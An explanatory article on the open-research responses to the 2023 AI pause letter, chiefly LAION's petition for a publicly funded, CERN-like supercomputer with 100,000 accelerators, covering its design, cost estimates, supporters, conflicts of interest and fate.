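# Calls for More Open AI Research in Answer to the 2023 Pause Letter, Including LAION's Petition for a Public Supercomputer

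## The pause letter and the open-research groups that opposed it

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to halt the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The American company OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, earlier in March 2023. Some researchers also objected to a handful of companies building powerful systems behind closed doors, but they wanted research to go faster, in the open and with public money.

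The best-known of these answers came from LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a small German non-profit that publishes datasets and models. On 29 March 2023 LAION opened a petition for a supercomputer that several governments would fund together, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN. Scientists would use it to train open models to rival GPT-4. LAION's co-founder Christoph Schuhmann told the news site Sifted that slowing AI development by law "is a lost battle because models will get more powerful anyway".

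### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technology. Its staff drafted the letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner who founded the Montreal institute Mila; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; and the heads of several non-profits. Other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

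The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause covering "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter also states that its proposal "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". The signatories wanted to pause the race towards ever-larger, unpredictable models and have researchers spend the time making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. In its FAQ, the institute added that the call concerned a "very small pool of actors" and did not affect products already on the market. Read strictly, the letter did not ask LAION to stop anything it was doing in March 2023. Even an open copy of GPT-4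 would have fallen outside the pause, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. The disagreement was over what should happen next and who should be able to look inside the most powerful models.

When asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute said that most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4.

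Some of the letter's longer-term demands overlapped with LAION's, especially public funding for technical safety research. Others were in tension with open publication. The signatories asked for systems "to track model leaks", which treats a model's spread beyond its developer as an accident to trace, whereas LAION published its models deliberately.

The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist John Hopfield. Emad Mostaque also signed; he was chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion and one of LAION's main supporters. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. It admitted that some people had maliciously added false names before it was ready to publish, after somebody shared the embargoed text on social media. The institute dates the letter to 22 March, while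 Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March, the day LAION's petition opened. The broken embargo may explain the difference.

The letter did not lead to a pause. Six months after its publication, when it had more than 30,000 signatures, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards more powerful models.

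### What "open" meant, and why GPT-4 was a sore point

GPT-4 is a foundation model, which developers first train on broad, general data and then adapt to many particular tasks. The first stage, pre-training, uses most of the computing. It runs on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that perform the arithmetic of machine learning quickly and in parallel. Mehdi Cherti, a LAION co-founder who worked at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, said in Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023) that even a comparatively small pre-training run quickly needs 300,000 GPU hours, or more than 34 years without a supercomputer. Spread perfectly over the roughly 4,000 GPUs of JUWELS, the Jülich machine, the same job would take about three days.

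Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights are published for download, but the weights alone do not show what data the model was trained on, and they are not enough to reproduce it. An open-source model, in the fuller sense, also comes with its code and enough information about its data for others to study and reproduce it. People still disagree about how much information about the data is enough.

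OpenAI has released the weights of some models while being less open about their training data. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) classes GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, as open-weight because anyone can download its 1.5 billion parameters, but the documentation of its eight million training pages is thin. OpenAI also released the weights of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, but not the 400 million pairs used to train it.

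| Model | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Public | Sources and filtering poorly documented |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | Public | Private |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Private | Private |
| OpenCLIP (LAION and partners) | Public | Public, as links and captions |

With GPT-4, the company closed both. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's risks and performance at length, including a simulated bar exam on which it scored in about the top tenth of test takers. Only one paragraph describes how the model was built. OpenAI pre-trained a Transformer, the usual neural-network design for language, to predict the next fragment of text using public and licensed data, then tuned it with human feedback. The company gave no further details of architecture, model size, hardware, training computation, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety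 implications".

One graph in the report illustrates how carefully OpenAI drew this boundary. Its engineers had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of the model's error, by fitting a curve to much smaller runs:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training computation, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The prediction was very close, even though it was based on runs that used between a thousand and ten thousand times less computation. But the horizontal axis sets GPT-4 equal to 1, so readers can see that the method works but not how much computation GPT-4's training used. A pause would have needed that number to set its threshold.

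OpenAI did commit to independent auditing, and planned to share technical details with additional third parties who could advise it on how much to disclose. But the company would still choose its own examiners, which was unlikely to satisfy people who thought any competent scientist should be able to check. Jenia Jitsev, another of LAION's co-founders at Jülich, had raised this objection in the Helmholtz interview two days before the petition. He said other scientists could not reproduce the companies' results, so they could not confirm the reported abilities, and nobody could independently check how a model was made or which data went into it. He considered this a safety problem as well as a scientific one.

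Disclosure did not return to its earlier level afterwards. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model family, reports that GPT-3 came with a large research paper, while OpenAI documented the models after GPT-4 in a scattered mix of system cards, launch posts and product pages.

### LAION before the petition

LAION began in 2021 on Discord, an online chat service. OpenAI had just shown DALL-E, which turns a written description into a picture. Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a high school in Hamburg, worried that large companies would respond by restricting access to more of their data. He wrote a rough program to collect captioned images and asked on Discord for help. CTPwiki's *LAION* reproduces his account of what followed. A volunteer who later turned out to be 15 wrote the server that split the work into small jobs, and when Schuhmann remarked that $5,000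 would probably buy a billion image-text pairs, a stranger offered to pay. After three months the group had 400 million pairs, which it released as LAION-400M. The founders then set up a small association, mainly to have a bank account.

Its largest dataset followed in 2022. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they made it:

1. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pulled out every image that carried alt-text, the short description that websites attach for blind readers and for search engines.
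2. They downloaded the images and discarded tiny files, very short captions and duplicates.
3. They ran each picture and its caption through OpenAI's CLIP, which turns both into lists of numbers, and measured how similar the two lists were.
4. They dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26.

The last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images, leaving 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. LAION distributes the images' web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves.

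The team then tested whether models trained on open data could match those trained on private data. They used the open software OpenCLIP to train copies of OpenAI's CLIP models on between 128 and 400 GPUs of the Jülich supercomputer. They compared the copies with the originals on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what a photograph shows. OpenAI's largest model in the comparison scored 75.6%. LAION's copy scored 72.8% when trained on 400 million pairs and 75.2% when trained on the 2.32 billion English pairs. The conference NeurIPS gave the work an outstanding-paper award.

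This was the strongest evidence LAION could bring to its petition, but it was limited. The group had matched a model whose design and weights OpenAI had already published, which is much easier than matching GPT-4, whose design nobody outside OpenAI knew. The open dataset also depended on OpenAI's generosity, since the LAION team filtered it with OpenAI's CLIP and thanked the company for the model. Jitsev later said that tests without the filter also worked, though less well, and that more data might close the gap.

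LAION chose to label most offensive material in its dataset instead of removing it. Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database* reported that the set contained millions of images of pornography, violence and hate symbols, some of which seemed to have shaped what Stable Diffusion produced. Schuhmann and colleagues had recommended only academic use, but this recommendation was not binding once the dataset was public.

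LAION was always short of money. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made a donation in 2021. Mostaque joined LAION's Discord chat and offered to pay for computing without conditions. The volunteers thought he was a crank at first, but about four weeks later they had cloud GPUs that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. When he launched Stability AI in 2022, he built Stable Diffusion on LAION's data and hired two LAION researchers. In MLcon's *AI as a Superpower* (2023), an interview from June of that year, Schuhmann said that most of LAION's support came as computing, and that its cash came primarily from Hugging Face and also from Stability AI. Approved LAION members could use idle GPUs on Stability's cluster of some 4,000 to 5,600.

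LAION, the leading critic of corporate control over AI, depended on a company for much of its hardware, and that company's chief executive had signed the pause letter. Schuhmann turned down job offers to stay independent. LAION's other large source of computing was publicly funded hours at Jülich, paid for by the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, a German body that funds time on national machines. Jitsev told Hahn, in *Open-source AI*, that even such state-funded supercomputers were too small compared with those of the industrial laboratories.

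### CERN, and earlier plans to copy it

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded by treaty in the 1950s. Its member states, now more than twenty, pay annual contributions roughly in proportion to national income. In return, their physicists share machines that no single country would sensibly build alone, the largest being the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to make its results generally available. It is easy to see why this model appeals to advocates of open AI, but the comparison is loose, because CERN publishes measurements of particles, while an open AI laboratory would publish tools that anyone could use the same day.

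In 2018, years before the pause letter, a group of European academics launched CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, a network they wanted to be as recognisable as CERN. They proposed a central "Hub" with a "Google-scale" data and computing centre, robotics laboratories and a store of datasets open to researchers across Europe. The Hub would have no permanent scientific staff, so that it would not drain talent from the laboratories around it.

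CLAIRE put the total funding at about ten times that of an EU Flagship project, "in the same ballpark as CERN", for at least ten years. The Flagships of that period had budgets of around €1 billion over a decade, which implies about €10 billion. The organisers argued in CLAIRE's *FAQ* that AI, like the sequencing of the human genome, was too important to leave to industry alone, and that the public should own the results of the research it paid for. They also gathered signatures online, but they wanted to support every branch of AI, including automated reasoning, and worried most that Europe would lose its scientists and its economic position. *Project Profile CLAIRE* (2021) still lists the facility, by then with "CERN-like infrastructure", among the project's goals.

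A German plan was narrower and included a cost estimate. In 2021 the German AI Association, a trade body, started LEAM (Large European AI Models), and the federal economics ministry later commissioned it to study whether Germany could build a computing centre solely for large AI models. Research institutes, companies and law firms jointly produced the feasibility study, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland*, which appeared in January 2023. In the foreword, the association's president, Jörg Bienert, asked readers to imagine Elon Musk buying Google's parent company and to consider whether Europeans could then still use the internet sensibly without Google. He feared Europe would become similarly dependent in AI.

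The study team proposed a dedicated supercomputer with a permanent staff who would train foundation models, prepare data and offer both to universities, start-ups and established firms. The Decoder's *German initiative aims to build a European AI infrastructure* gives an estimated cost of €350 million to €400 million to cover the infrastructure and services for open-source foundation models. According to the study, 73% of existing foundation models came from the United States and 15% from China. Four in five of the companies surveyed favoured developing large models based on European values, though this result deserves some caution because a trade association for AI firms was running the project.

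The German government had a costed plan for a public AI computing centre two months before LAION asked for one. LEAM argued for the centre on grounds of industrial competitiveness and digital sovereignty, and its design gave priority to the needs of German companies.

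## What LAION's petition asked governments to build

LAION wanted a larger machine than the German AI Association had planned, owned and used by a much wider group. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) described the proposed facility in a few paragraphs and left much of its design open. Schuhmann and Jitsev wrote the text with two other LAION members, Huu Nguyen and Robert Kaczmarczyk.

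LAION published the text on its own website and put a nearly identical version up for signature on openPetition, a German platform for citizens' petitions. The proposed design is the same in both, but the openPetition version is blunter. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) warns of a monopoly of "Microsoft, OpenAI, and Google", while the version on LAION's site mentions only "large corporations". Both versions reject a pause, arguing that it would push AI development out of sight.

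### Owners, machines and overseers

LAION addressed the petition to the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. On its website, it added "other willing countries" without naming any. The petition did not mention China, and would probably have excluded it anyway by requiring that democratically elected institutions in the participating nations oversee the facility.

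The facility would house "a diverse array of machines" with at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators, which could be GPUs or ASICs (chips designed for one kind of job). The petition did not specify a chip generation, although Nvidia's new H100 was about three times as fast for training as the A100s at Jülich. It also did not specify whether all 100,000 chips should work as one machine. The chips in a single training run have to exchange results constantly over fast links, so ten separate clusters of 10,000 chips would serve many research groups well but could not easily be combined to train a rival to GPT-4.

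Experts from machine learning and supercomputing would operate the machines. The role of the elected institutions is less clear. Under the petition's wording, a parliament could approve a yearly budget and leave the rest to the scientists, or it could rule on individual training runs.

Two weeks later, Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a think tank that argues for publicly funded digital infrastructure, welcomed the plan in *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023). He describes it as democratizing AI through both public oversight of development and open release of the results. He also saw it as an answer to companies such as OpenAI, which had moved away from open models on grounds of safety and responsible use. Under LAION's plan, elected institutions would make sure that people used open models responsibly.

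These two kinds of democracy conflict. Once the laboratory publishes a model's weights, no parliament can decide who runs them or for what purpose. A parliament can have influence only before then, over what the laboratory trains and whether it publishes the weights.

### Models, data and users

The petition confusingly promises researchers access to "advanced AI models, such as GPT-4", then refers in the next sentence to "making these models open source". Read literally, this asks governments to open up OpenAI's own model, which governments had no obvious way of doing. Hahn reports a more sensible aim, which was to build open replicas as quickly as possible.

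The models would handle sound, video, text and program code. Researchers would also get the training data, so they could find out what a model had learned from. They could not do this with GPT-4, which OpenAI offered only through a chat service and an API, which lets customers send text and get text back without access to the model itself.

The petition did not specify what the training data would be, who would choose it or what would happen to copyrighted material. One commenter on openPetition worried about paying for a powerful model without knowing its data, and found it "quite disturbing" that the proposal did not cover the subject. Others objected that LAION had already built its datasets from artists' work without asking them. Another comment carries the name of Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher in Oregon. Its writer agreed that "we do need a computing facility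 of the kind proposed" but thought the petition oversold large language models, called them too untruthful for most uses, and wanted a greater diversity of approaches.

Small and medium-sized companies would be the main economic beneficiaries. They could fine-tune the laboratory's models, or train them a little further on their own examples, while keeping control of both the weights and their data. LAION expected public bodies to want the same thing, and its petition listed municipal administrations and social organisations among those who should not have to rely on the benevolence of a few companies.

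The last component was a set of safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology.

### The board and the security checks

Schuhmann gave some of the missing details in an interview four weeks after the petition opened. According to Smith (2023), in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, he wanted a "well-curated board of directors" with AI professors, open-source researchers and people from mid-sized businesses. Politicians and scientists would elect it "without years of bureaucracy". The board would quickly decide who got computing time, as long as applicants passed "basic security checks". Smith does not explain what the checks would cover.

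This arrangement differs from the one in the petition. Elected politicians would help choose the board, but its seats would go to the same groups that would be applying for computing time. Research councils accept a similar conflict of interest when scientists judge each other's applications, so the conflict need not rule out the arrangement. But nobody on Schuhmann's list would be responsible for representing the wider public or for arguing that the laboratory should not train a particular model.

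He thought governments would "need to act quickly" for the machine to be worth building. At the existing public centres, scientists had to apply for time, competing with researchers from other fields. Hahn describes how Jitsev and colleagues in the United States and Canada applied for time on JUWELS and on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

In his undated slides, *Democratizing AI through community organizing*, Schuhmann made the request only to the European Union. He wanted it to offer the supercomputer to companies and researchers the way governments provide roads, electricity and water. The comparison is a better guide to his politics than to how the facility would work, because drivers don't have to apply to use a road, while 100,000 accelerators would attract far more requests than they could serve, and someone would have to turn most of them down.

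### What the authors left open

The petition does not specify a legal form, site, timetable or formula for dividing the costs among the five governments. Its heading calls for an "international organization", but the text underneath describes a facility. An international organization such as CERN has its own treaty, budget and staff, whereas several governments could share a computer by renting time on it.

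The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, later commissioned a comparative legal study for its own version of a CERN for AI. According to CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, the study recommended a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership that EU law already provides for. The member countries would keep control. At first, these would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, together with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. CFG does not mention the United States or Australia, two of the five addressees of LAION's petition, among the partners for this first stage.

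A more serious gap is that the petition did not say what should happen if the facility's safety researchers concluded that a finished model was too dangerous to publish. It called for the facility's models to be open source and for the safety researchers to study dangerous developments under regulations from democratic institutions. Those regulations would presumably cover such a case, but a veto over publication would have to exist before the first large training run. Afterwards there would be pressure to release an expensive model that taxpayers had paid for, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

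In fairness, this was a short public appeal. The German plan needed a full feasibility study to get as far as a cost estimate.

### How quickly the machine could train GPT-4

The authors did not explain how they arrived at 100,000 accelerators, but a rough calculation shows what the number would buy. Engineers count training computation in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The time a training run takes is then:

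training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Estimation*, a methods guide from the AI research institute Epoch AI, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50%. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took a total of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the calculation below rounds to 2 × 10²⁵.

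A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast from before the model's release, gives the A100 a peak of 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the usual choice for training large models. With 32-bit numbers, its peak is 19.5 trillion. The H100 reaches about 1,000 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, but only for calculations that skip zeros, which are of little use in training.

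A machine with 100,000 A100s at 35% utilisation would run at 100,000 × 312 trillion × 0.35, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that speed, 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take 1.8 million seconds, or about 21 days. The table repeats the calculation for other machines and utilisation rates.

| Machine | At 30% | At 35% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUWELS, about 4,000 A100s | 618 days | 530 days | 371 days |
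| 100,000 A100s | 25 days | 21 days | 15 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 7.7 days | 6.6 days | 4.6 days |

JUWELS would need more than a year at best, even if every other scientist in Germany stopped using it. This supports Jitsev's complaint that the public machines were too small.

Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate low-precision, however, and its methods guide cites the model as an example of a speculative entry, because Epoch had to infer the hardware and the length of the run from secondhand reports. For speculative entries, it allows an error of up to about 31 times in either direction. At those extremes, the 21 days could be less than one day or almost two years. The ratios between the machines do not depend on the estimate, so 100,000 A100s would still be 25 times as fast as JUWELS.

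One check suggests the true error is much smaller. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts GPT-4's original training run at 90 to 100 days. By the same formula, finishing a job of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time would take about 21,000 to 24,000 A100s, close to the widely repeated rumour of 25,000. LAION was therefore asking for at least four times the hardware that OpenAI probably used, enough to retrain GPT-4 in three weeks.

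Hardware was only part of the problem, since OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design secret. Schuhmann was still confident, telling Hahn that outsiders could work out enough from similar models. Meta had trained its language model LLaMA on about 1.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Schuhmann guessed that OpenAI had used ten times as many for GPT-4, probably with images as well. He also suspected that GPT-4 used a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token.

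These guesses are compatible with Epoch AI's figure. Epoch's rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, counting only the parameters active on each token. With 15 trillion tokens, a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies about 220 billion active parameters, somewhat more than GPT-3's 175 billion. Jitsev, who was more careful than his colleague, thought a mixture of experts quite certain but told Hahn that everything else was speculation.

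### The price

Schuhmann told Sifted that governments would need to invest $1 billion to $5 billion. In his slides he wrote "100k GPUS, ~5B $". The range works out to $10,000 to $50,000 per accelerator. Even $1 billion is more than twice the cost of the German plan.

In 2023 an A100 cost roughly $10,000 and an H100 $25,000 or more. The lower budget of $1 billion would therefore have bought 100,000 A100s, with no money left for servers, cables or a building. The upper budget of $5 billion is more realistic, since 100,000 H100s would have taken at least half of it and left up to $2.5 billion for the rest of the centre.

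Rental prices provide a second check. Epoch AI's work on OpenAI's spending uses a market rate of about $2 per hour for an H100. At that rate, 100,000 of them cost $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. Schuhmann's $5 billion would rent them for just under three years, and his $1 billion for about seven months. The rate is from a later period, when H100s were easier to find, so the money would probably have run out sooner in 2023.

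Neither the petition nor the interview includes running costs, but Epoch AI's guide has a formula for the power such a machine draws. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, the server around it raises this by a factor of 1.82, and cooling and other building losses add about 8%. The total for 100,000 chips is about 138 megawatts. The electricity alone would cost around $120 million for a year of full use, at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

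Replacing the hardware would be the more awkward expense. CERN can run a collider for decades, but LAION asked for state-of-the-art chips, and Nvidia releases a faster generation every couple of years. Governments would have to treat the hardware as a recurring cost, more like their annual contributions to CERN than a single payment.

The sums were still modest beside what companies were planning to spend. Hahn cites leaked business documents showing that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, intended to spend $5 billion developing a model ten times as powerful as the best then available. Anthropic apparently expected that from 2025 or 2026 nobody would be able to catch up with the large, well-funded laboratories. The documents also mention a training run on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what Epoch AI now estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. In April 2023, nobody outside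 OpenAI could be sure how much computing an open rival to GPT-4 would need.

### 100,000 accelerators by the standards of 2026

LAION's number looked very high in early 2023. Epoch AI measures data centres in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a site's computing power. The first site it records at 100,000 is Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI brought to that size in September 2024, 17 months after the petition.

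The record has since doubled about every seven months. Meta's Prometheus site reached about 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026, and Epoch AI projected that Musk's second site, Colossus 2, would reach 1.1 million by July. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as the largest by computing power. LAION's facility would have about 9% of Colossus 2's capacity with H100s, and under 3% with A100s. The largest site by electrical power is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, roughly eight times what 100,000 H100s and their servers would draw.

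Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released in early 2025, with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twenty times its estimate for GPT-4. By the same formula, 100,000 H100s would need five months for a run of that size. LAION's machine could still have trained models near the frontier in 2025, but each run would have displaced all other research on the machine for about five months.

This makes the timetable the weakest part of the plan. If a doubling every seven months continued for three years, the largest private machine would grow about 35-fold while governments were still negotiating and building. Because the laboratory had to keep up with industry, a share of the leading companies' capacity or a yearly budget for new hardware would have been a better target than a fixed number of chips. The European Union nevertheless chose the same number for the "AI gigafactories" it later announced,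 each of which will have at least 100,000 H100 equivalents, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation.

### Signatures and submission

LAION's petition closed on 28 June 2023 with 3,627 signatures, well short of its goal of 10,000. About 60% of them came in the first month. The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*, published with more than two months left to sign, reports over 2,000 signatures, about 22% of the goal. Most of those came from the United States and Germany, and about 1,000 came from the EU. Several well-known researchers backed the petition, but it never reached the wider public. By early May, the pause letter had drawn more than seven times the petition's final total.

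It is unclear whether LAION ever delivered the petition. The openPetition page gives a submission date of 1 June 2023, but it also has a notice that the petitioner did not submit the petition, and it marks the last stage of the process as failed. The date is also odd because it falls four weeks before signature collection ended.

The notice may be automatic. On another petition with the same label, *Legalization of motor bikes driving through traffic jams*, openPetition's staff say they assume a petition was not submitted if the petitioner posts no news and leaves the status unchanged for 12 months after the collection ends. The notice is therefore weak evidence that LAION did nothing, though the date is also only weak evidence that it acted. According to *Handing over*, openPetition's guide for campaigners, petitioners are responsible for delivering their petitions and updating the status.

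No single office could have received LAION's petition. The European Parliament accepts petitions from any EU citizen or EU-based organisation on matters that lie within the EU's powers and affect them directly. LAION, a German association, could have petitioned it, but would have had to approach the US, UK, Canadian and Australian governments separately. No public reply from any of the five addressees has come to light.

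LAION also made part of its request in an open letter to the European Parliament, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*. It asked the EU to establish large public supercomputing facilities where European researchers could study open foundation models "under controlled conditions".

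## Who backed the petition, and who else asked for more open research

In April 2023, while LAION was still collecting signatures for its petition, Hahn named nine well-known figures in AI who supported it. Five were academics, three worked for companies or projects closely involved with LAION, and one worked for the chip maker Intel.

In the same four weeks, other people published their own answers to the pause letter. Most shared LAION's dislike of secrecy, but few wanted faster research. Some people who favoured open or public AI had signed the pause letter.

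### The nine supporters and their reasons

| Supporter | Post at the time | Connection to LAION or its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Surya Ganguli | Theoretical physicist at Stanford University | None known |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Head of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA | None known |
| Irina Rish | Professor of machine learning in Montreal | Took part in LAION's research |
| Kristian Kersting | AI professor in Darmstadt and co-director of the research centre hessian.AI | A researcher from his group helped write the LAION-5B paper |
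| Thomas Wolf | Co-founder of Hugging Face | His company gave LAION money |
| Konrad Koerding | Researcher at the University of Pennsylvania | None known |
| Joscha Bach | Cognitive scientist and AI researcher at Intel | His employer made AI accelerators |
| David Ha | Head of strategy at Stability AI | His company gave LAION computing time |
| Robin Rombach | Main author of Stable Diffusion | His team trained the model on LAION's data |

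Their reasons are harder to establish, because Hahn does not quote any of the nine and LAION published no statements from them alongside the petition. A backer could have supported it only because they wanted the supercomputer, without a firm view on whether a pause would be dangerous.

Bach came closest to giving a reason, though he was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across all mental tasks, and not about LAION's machine. Goertzel (2023), in *Don’t Shut Down AI Development*, quotes him as saying there may be a 10% chance that people will die if we build AGI, and a 100% chance that they will die if we don't. The 10% refers to a catastrophe and the 100% to ordinary mortality, so the comparison only works for someone who thinks everybody dying at once is no worse than everybody dying eventually. The argument also favors building AGI under any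 ownership, including a secretive company's, so it supports LAION's wish for speed much better than its wish for openness.

Ordinary supporters explained themselves more freely on openPetition, where visitors could post arguments for and against the plan. Most of the leading arguments in favour were about power, with commenters fearing that a few people would decide in private how everyone else could use the technology. One wrote that AI would matter far more than particle physics in the coming decades, so the research deserved an international effort at least as large as CERN. Only one leading comment was mainly about speed. The highest-scoring argument in favour got 4.4 and the highest against got 1.9, so the people scoring them probably mostly supported LAION already.

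### What the supporters stood to gain

Wolf had a clear interest in the petition. Hugging Face was LAION's main source of cash, and its business depends on people having good open models to download. It would have benefited greatly from a public laboratory that gave away rivals to GPT-4.

LAION's ties to Stability AI were closer. Schuhmann told ML Conference that in May 2022 Mostaque said he wanted to give computing time to Rombach, then a student in Heidelberg. Schuhmann sent Rombach LAION-Aesthetics, a list of images that LAION had scored for how attractive they looked. Stability AI had supported that dataset too. Rombach's team trained the first prototype of Stable Diffusion on it, and Stability AI took over the model and named it. By April 2023 the company was seeking a valuation of $4 billion, which Gulf News attributed largely to LAION's data.

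One commenter on openPetition criticized LAION as "deeply entangled with Stability AI". Others on Twitter asked whether the petition was a marketing gimmick, according to Analytics India Magazine's *‘Pause of Giant AI Experiments’ is A Misguided Approach*.

Schuhmann denied that LAION was a satellite of Stability AI. He said the company approached LAION when the LAION-5B dataset was almost finished, although earlier in the same interview he said it was just under 70% complete. Either way, LAION had its method, its first dataset and most of its second before Mostaque got involved, which is good evidence against the claim that he created it. By 2023, however, LAION was using his GPUs, and his company's head of strategy endorsed its petition.

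It is less clear whether Stability AI would have profited from the plan. With only a few thousand GPUs, it could not have trained a rival to GPT-4 by itself, so free models of that size would have saved it a lot of money. But its selling point was open models, and a publicly funded laboratory with 100,000 accelerators would have been a strong competitor.

LAION's researchers had the most direct interest in the petition. Jitsev's employer, the Jülich centre, is the kind of institution that would help run the new machine. Rish was more of an insider than an outside endorser, since Hahn describes her as involved in LAION and she applied with Jitsev for time on public supercomputers. Schuhmann said that LAION and Rish's institute, Mila, had received 6 million GPU hours on the American supercomputer Summit. A machine with 100,000 accelerators could supply that many in two and a half days.

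Schuhmann acknowledged to ML Conference that a public supercomputer "would also be great for groups like LAION". Physicists who campaign for a new collider also stand to benefit from it, and that doesn't make their physics wrong. But governments should not rely only on LAION for estimates of how much computing researchers need.

Bach's connection is the most remote. Intel could have bid to supply some of the accelerators, but there is no sign that he was speaking for the company.

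### Why Stability AI's chief executive signed the pause letter

Ha backed a petition against the pause while his chief executive, Mostaque, was asking for one. Mostaque still supported open models. When Stability AI raised $101 million in 2022, he said in the company's announcement that the world would realise AI's potential only "if the technology is open and accessible to all".

The two positions are compatible, because the pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Stability AI had no model close to that powerful and could have kept publishing its models throughout the six months. A pause would therefore have restricted Mostaque very little while holding back the companies ahead of him. Goertzel thought most signatories were sincere but suspected some of wanting to slow their competitors while they caught up, and there is no good evidence about which group Mostaque belonged to.

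He resigned in March 2024 after quarrels with investors and the departure of many senior staff, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also reported that he would now work on the concentration of power in AI, which was LAION's main worry too. But after a row with investors he had a motive to give a high-minded explanation for leaving, so his statement is weak evidence of why he signed in 2023.

### Scrutiny and access without more speed

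Tarkowski replied to the pause letter on 30 March, the day after LAION opened its petition. In Open Future's *AI is already out there. We need commons-based governance, not a moratorium* (2023), he accused the signatories of "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks. They had written about "digital minds" and catastrophe. He thought most of the harm AI does is mundane and comes from systems already in use, so a moratorium on future models would do nothing about it.

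Tarkowski proposed commons-based governance instead, an idea from the study of shared resources such as fisheries and pastures, where the people who depend on a resource agree on rules for using it. He was especially interested in training data, which he thought needed better governance even though it gets less attention than talk of nonhuman minds. He wanted developers to open models and datasets to scrutiny, and complained that the signatories had left out measures for transparency, attribution and traceability. This was a little unfair, because the signatories did ask for watermarking and provenance systems. However, those systems help people trace what a model has produced and would not show outsiders what data it was trained on.

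Commons-based governance does not fit well with how LAION had worked, because a commons needs rules its members can enforce, and LAION could only recommend how people should use its image dataset.

Tarkowski welcomed LAION's petition two weeks later, arguing that governments should build public alternatives to commercial AI as well as regulate and possibly curb it. He never asked for research to speed up, and he did not address the phrase "keeping up the progress tempo", which LAION had put in the title of the version on its own site.

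Hahn also quotes Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who shared the worry about power. He saw no point in fearing a loss of control to algorithms, because they have no instinct for power, and worried much more about the people who make them. He thought ethics and research into AI's effects would remain ineffective as long as a few companies made the decisions. Hahn reports no proposal from him for changing this.

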